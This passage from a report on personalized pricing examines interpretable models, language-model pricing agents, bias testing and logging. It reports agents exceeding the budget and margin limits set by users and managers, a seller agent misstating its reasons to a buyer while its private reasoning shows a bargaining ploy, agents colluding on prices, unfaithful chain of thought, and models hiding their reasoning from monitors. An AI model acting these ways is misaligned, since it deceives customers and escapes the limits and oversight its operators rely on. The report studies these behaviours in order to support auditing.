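the parent who rarely compares would pay $24.50. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals would then all give $3 for being a new parent and $1.50 for rarely comparing, whenever the comparison shopper lacked that trait. With the 200 shoppers described earlier, the change would cut expected profit by about 0.4%. The shop would keep about 85% of what personalization earns over its best single price of $20.98. A shop with stronger interactions would lose more.

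*Learning to Price* (2026) applies the same idea to products, treating a price as a sum of prices for features. A phone's price is the price of the basic device plus amounts for storage, camera and software. This explains why one phone costs more than another, but explaining a personalized price would also require an amount for each fact about the buyer used to set it.

Decision trees are another readable way to set prices. In *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization* (2020), a complex model first learns how likely each customer is to buy at each price. A simpler program then uses those predictions to sort customers into groups with a few yes-or-no questions, and sets one price for each group. In one simulation, trees with about five prices earned 3.37 per customer, compared with 3.39 for the complex model and 3.49 for a seller who knew demand perfectly. The difference between the trees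 and the complex model was within the margin of error. In a harder simulation with 20 inputs, trees earned 2.14 on average when the best possible was 2.94. Part of that loss came from having only 5,000 observations to learn from.

The method also produced prices from real grocery records. Its tree for strawberries set a price of $1.49 a pound for low-income households and $2.99 for high-income households that did not rent. A second model, trained on separate data, predicted that these prices would bring in 67% more revenue per customer than the store's existing prices, but nobody tested the new prices on actual shoppers. Anyone reading the tree can see that it charges some households more because they have higher incomes, which Maryland's food price law would probably forbid.

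Airlines already work with readable rules because they file their fare rules with a central publisher. For a large international airline, the complex model used 65 inputs, while the decision trees used only six for each route, such as how early the customer booked and whether the trip included a Saturday night. None of the inputs described the customer. When tested on a model fitted to the airline's sales, the trees' prices still did better than its current first-class prices.

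The clearest figure for lost profit comes from marketing. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) compares a neural network with a rule of three short clauses for deciding which customers should receive a mailing. The rule earned $2.80 per person, which was 23 cents (7.5%) less than the network and 16% more than mailing everyone. It therefore kept nearly two-thirds of the network's gain over mailing everyone. These profits come from choosing whom to contact, not from setting prices. According to the study, complex models should also do better as customers become more varied and datasets larger.

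## Explaining a price set by a language model

Ordinary pricing software gives the same price every time it runs on the same inputs. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different prices. Suppose the thermometer shop replaces its formula with a pricing agent, an AI system that sets or negotiates prices with little human review. The parent might see $26 on one visit and $24 on the next, though nothing in her record has changed.

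### What merchants use

In most large companies, a language model can suggest a price cut but a person still has to make it, according to commercetools, which sells e-commerce software. Anthropic's *Commerce agent* describes a typical design that merchants can copy. The agent reads the store's analytics, inventory and pricing systems and recommends changes. Separate software checks each change against limits, such as the largest price change the store allows, when the agent proposes it and again when it takes effect. A person must also approve the change outside the chat, so typing "approved" to the agent has no effect.

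More than 230,000 independent sellers on Amazon use its Seller Assistant each month. It suggests, among other things, which slow-selling items to mark down, and sellers accept more than 90% of its recommendations. That figure covers every kind of recommendation, and it may just mean that the advice is good. But under the EU's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, a seller who approves nearly every suggested price may struggle to argue that a person set the prices.

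These tools mostly change a product's price for everyone, while negotiating agents set a price for one shopper at a time. Nibble, a British startup's chatbot, gave a software engineer 8% off a mattress, bringing the price to £870 (Fortune, 2024). A customer of the fashion retailer Oh Polly reported getting a £150 dress for £98, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right*. At the retailer Industry West, 28% of shoppers who started haggling reached a deal and about 3% went on to buy (Digital Commerce 360).

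A haggling agent may not need a customer record, because the shopper supplies the data as she types. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,892 second-hand products to test how well agents track what a buyer has revealed over a long negotiation. Several of the researchers work for the Chinese retail group Alibaba. An agent that does well on this test can probably also make a good estimate of what the buyer would pay.

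### Trials with real goods

Anthropic has published a detailed account of an AI agent setting real prices. In 2025 one of its Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It could search the web, message customers, keep notes and change the prices at the checkout. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into giving out numerous discount codes, and that it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when a citrus fruit went from $2.50 to $2.95. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost every customer was staff, the agent announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

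Two colleagues could therefore pay different prices simply because one of them had asked for a discount. Only the chat logs would show this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it research costs before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added another agent as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared blind spots. When the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop, the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

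Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much the choice of model matters. Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who had no say once the bargaining began. Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run's deals counted. In that run, the agents made 186 sales worth just over $4,000. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

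The language model Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Nothing about either person explains that $27 gap, so a true statement of reasons would have to name the model. Participants did not notice the difference and rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

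### Small changes that move the price

The instructions given to a model can also change its prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents competed as sellers, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. When the instructions also pointed out that undercutting a rival usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level.

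Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the information an agent receives can matter as much as its instructions. They simulated two sellers of an identical product whose customers all buy from the cheaper one. Ordinary learning algorithms usually push the price down close to cost in this market. Language model agents kept prices high when they set a price every period and received the full price history, including the rival's. Agents that revised their prices every 25 periods, using a summary of their own profits, ended up pricing near cost.

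The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices the most, while the format of the agent's answer made little difference. They ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, an investigator who read only the agent's instructions could miss the main cause of a price.

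The opening offer can also affect the final price. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) had GPT-4o agents negotiate with each other. In one example, an apartment seller that opened at $2,550 settled at $2,150, while one set up to anchor the buyer with a high first offer opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. In 32 of 50 such cases, the buying agents reported more satisfaction with the anchoring seller, although they had agreed to higher prices.

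In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they set beforehand. The two results are compatible if the first price named affects the final price more than the tone of the bargaining does.

### Names and ways of writing

A language model learns people's stereotypes from the text they wrote, so it might quote different prices to customers with different names. The closest test to retail pricing is *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), in which a model called Jev recommends an opening price for a car buyer. The buyer is always a 30-year-old bank systems analyst in an affluent part of Chicago. Only the name changes, and it comes from a list of 125 that suggest White, Black or Hispanic women and men. In a second version, the request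 also includes the buyer's ethnicity and sex.

Evidence of racial and gender bias in language models' decisions outside pricing is mixed. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which names associated with Black women received the worst advice across 42 kinds of request. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In that study, asking the model to rate applicants instead of ranking them changed the results about as much as the applicants' names did.

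The same paper reports that, across 14.8 million requests, different signals of the same group, such as a name or a stated identity, produced only partly overlapping changes. An agent could therefore pass a test that uses names and still fail one that uses another signal.

Deleting a customer's name may not be enough when an agent haggles over the price. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* found that markers of race, gender and age in a person's writing consistently affected the models' answers. The parent's messages to an agent selling thermometers would carry such markers even if the shop removed every field from her record.

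### The reason the model gives

Regulation B requires a lender's actual reasons, and the EU's Court of Justice asks for the principles "actually applied". An agent can easily produce a fluent reason for any price, and a shop might print it on the notice even if it played no part in setting the price.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favored answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

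If those rates applied to prices, and diaper orders had influenced 100 quotes, the written reasoning would fail to mention the orders for 61 to 75 of them. The rates come from exam questions and from two models that are nearly two years old, so this is a warning, not an estimate for any current agent.

An explanation requested afterward can also be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed that it ended in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers think it learned to explain addition from text that people had written, and learned to do addition separately.

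The same thing could happen with prices. People usually justify a high price by pointing to costs, quality or short supply, so a model asked to justify $26 may well offer one of those reasons, whatever produced the number.

An agent trained to sell may also give buyers an explanation that its private reasoning contradicts. In a simulation in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent negotiated over a baby product listed at $34.99. It told a buyer that it could not accept less than the list price, but its private reasoning described this as a way to signal seriousness and get a higher offer. It then sold to the same buyer for $32.50. If a shop's agent did this to a real customer, the shop would face an ordinary deception claim, and the shop's own log would be the best evidence against it.

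Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study from November, *What Affects Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Across the Model Lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pricing a thermometer is easy compared with the problems in such tests, so a model may not need to write out any steps.

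The shop can still use the stated reason as a lead. If the reasoning mentions diaper orders, the shop can remove them and see whether the price falls. Bichler and colleagues similarly treat their agents' notes as behavior to check against actions and outcomes. An investigator who finds a log line such as "new parent, unlikely to compare prices" has good reason to look further, but the absence of such a line proves little.

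### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In the arithmetic study, they replaced part of the network with a simplified copy built from features, which are units that each respond to a recognizable idea. They then mapped how the features influenced one another for a single request. To test the map, they suppressed a feature in the real model and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

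Removing the diaper orders from the input might lower the thermometer's price, but that would not show whether the orders had suggested a new parent, a woman or a well-off household. The answer could decide a discrimination claim, and suppressing features inside the model might help find it. If suppressing a "new parent" feature lowered the price and suppressing a "woman" feature did not, the shop would have some evidence of the inference behind the $26.

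That evidence would be incomplete. The researchers found their maps satisfying for only about a quarter of the requests they tried. Tracing even a few dozen words took hours of work, and a pricing agent may read many pages before it quotes a price. The simplified copy also leaves out part of the computation, so failing to find a "woman" feature would not prove that the price was unaffected by the customer's sex. The method is therefore better at finding a cause than at ruling one out, which is what a seller needs to do to show that protected-class data played no part.

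Most merchants rent a model over the internet and never see its activations, so only the developer could examine them, unless the merchant ran a model whose weights are public. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate activations into readable text, in work it calls Natural Language Autoencoders. The translation is itself a model's output, so a merchant would still have to test it before putting it on a notice.

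### Controls outside the model

If a shop sends the agent only the product, its cost, the stock and past sales totals, the agent cannot charge the parent more because of her diaper orders, however it reasons. A log of what the shop sent would prove this, as it could for Delta's fares. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) shows that data can still be personal after customers' identities are removed. Its simulated customers have only ID numbers, but the agent sees what each of them bought before and chooses a profit margin for each. A real shop that set prices this way in New York would need the state's price label.

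Haggling makes the inputs harder to restrict because the agent has to read the customer's messages. One solution is for the language model to handle the conversation and pass only the amount of each offer to a fixed program, which accepts it or returns a counteroffer. The customer's way of writing then cannot affect the program's answer, as long as the model copies the amounts correctly and does not discourage some customers more than others.

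The shop can also cap the agent's prices, as ZipRecruiter's managers did with their model, if ordinary software enforces the limit on each price the agent proposes. Amazon's older rule-based tool, *Automate pricing*, requires sellers to set a minimum price and lets them add a maximum. Written instructions are a weaker safeguard than limits enforced by software. Project Vend's manager agent declared that nothing should sell below a 50% margin, then kept approving lenient treatment. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) describes research in which negotiating agents broke the budget limits their users had set.

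If the thermometer shop allows only prices from $20 to $22, no two shoppers' prices can differ by more than $2, and anyone can confirm this by reading the rule. A limit also protects the shop from its own agent. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honor an unauthorized discount its chatbot offered, Fortune reports.

The log has to cover more than it would for a statistical model. Besides the customer's data and the software version, the shop needs the full instructions, the conversation, every web page or database result the agent read, any notes the agent wrote to itself, the price it proposed, and any changes a rule or an employee made afterward. The shop should also keep its own copy. Amazon's repricing tool, for example, offers 30 days of detailed history, but companies have 45 days to answer the FTC's 2026 orders.

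The shop may be unable to reproduce an old price even with a complete log, because AI companies retire old models. It is safer to test the agent while it is in use and save the results.

### Testing the thermometer agent

When an agent sets the price, one rerun without the diaper orders shows little, because the price can change between runs even if the record doesn't. The shop has to run the parent's record many times with the orders and many times without them, then compare the average prices. Everything else has to stay the same, so the agent has to read saved copies of any web pages it uses.

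The number of runs depends on how much the price varies by chance. Let s be the standard deviation of the price over repeated runs, a measure of its typical distance from the average, and let g be the gap the shop wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each version of the record needs about

16 × (s/g)²

runs. If s is $2, the numbers are:

| True gap in average price | Runs needed for each version |
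|---|---|
| $6.00 | 4 |
| $2.00 | 17 |
| $1.00 | 64 |
| $0.50 | 250 |
| $0.25 | 1,000 |
| $0.10 | 6,300 |

Detecting a price gap half as large takes four times as many runs. A shop can find a $6 gap in a minute, but finding a 25-cent gap takes 2,000 runs in total, or about five and a half hours if the shop does them one at a time and each takes ten seconds. An outsider who had to create a believable account for every run could hardly do that many.

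Suppose 1,000 runs with the parent's full record average $25.10, and 1,000 without the diaper orders average $21.30. The orders then raise her price by $3.80 on average, give or take about 18 cents. The 90 cents between $25.10 and the $26 she saw was chance. An honest notice would have to mention both the orders and chance, and it would be odd to tell a customer that she paid 90 cents more for no reason. The shop could avoid having to do so by running the agent many times and charging the average.

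*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reduces the chance variation by offering the model ten prices between $28,750 and $30,895 and weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the thermometer agent gave $20 a probability of 60% and $26 a probability of 40%, the weighted price would be $22.40. A few calls can then replace hundreds of runs, as long as the agent chooses from a fixed list and the shop can see the probabilities.

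Testing for discrimination by name takes more care, because the agent may price names within the same group differently. A thousand runs each for one woman's name and one man's name show only how the agent treats those two names. Suppose the average price varies between names in the same group with a standard deviation of 50 cents. With 20 names in each group, the shop could reliably detect only a gap of about 44 cents or more between the groups, however many times it ran each name. To detect a gap of 25 cents, it would need at least 63 names per group.

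Testing many traits at once is also likely to raise false alarms. With 36 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one apparently significant result is about 84%. The simplest correction requires much stronger evidence from each comparison, which roughly doubles the number of runs needed. The shop should also choose its comparisons in advance, since it could otherwise keep testing until it found a result it liked.

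The test has to use the whole system, with its real instructions and typical customer records. *AgentFairBench* cites a finding that instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simplified tests but stopped working once researchers added realistic detail. The shop would need to repeat the test whenever it altered the model, the instructions or the information the agent receives, since each of these can change prices.

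### When the buyer is also software

Some shoppers now use an AI agent to buy for them. *Private Again* (2026), a law article, argues that this restores shoppers' anonymity, because the shop deals with the agent and learns little about the customer. It predicts that retailers will respond by banning agents or demanding proof that a human is buying. It also warns that anonymity makes discrimination harder to prove.

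A buyer's anonymity may offer little protection. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) identifies a new way for sellers to learn what someone would pay. An agent that faithfully acts in character for its user can reveal that amount during the purchase, even without cookies or browsing history.

A seller might also set prices according to which model a buyer's agent runs on. *PriceBench* (2026) measured how strongly different models react to price when they make bookings. If the same reactions applied to thermometers, raising the price from $20 to $26 would cut the odds that an agent running on GPT-5.4 picks the shop over a given rival by 84%. For an agent running on Qwen3 30B-A3B, a smaller Chinese model, the odds would fall by only 10%. A shop that could recognize the models would have a reason to charge the Qwen user more, even if it knew nothing else about her.

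An AI agent that shops for a buyer can also act on assumptions about that buyer. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 506 everyday situations in which GPT-5.4 made different choices when playing people of different races, genders and political views. The researchers deliberately searched for such cases, so the number does not show how common they are. An AI travel agent that booked a cheaper flight with two stops because of a stereotype about its user's budget would change what she pays, even if the airline did not personalize its prices.

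New York's label and the EU's notice are both designed for a person looking at the price. If an agent reads the disclosure and completes the purchase without passing it on to the shopper, it is unclear whether the seller has complied.

Anthropic's design for a store's own shopping agent suggests a partial answer. The agent fills the cart, but the customer confirms a summary in the store's app before paying. In the design's telecom example, the store's server writes the fee disclosures, so the model cannot reword them. A shop's server could add the price notice to that summary in the same way. This would not work for an outside agent that pays by itself, since only the agent's developer could make sure the notice reached the shopper.
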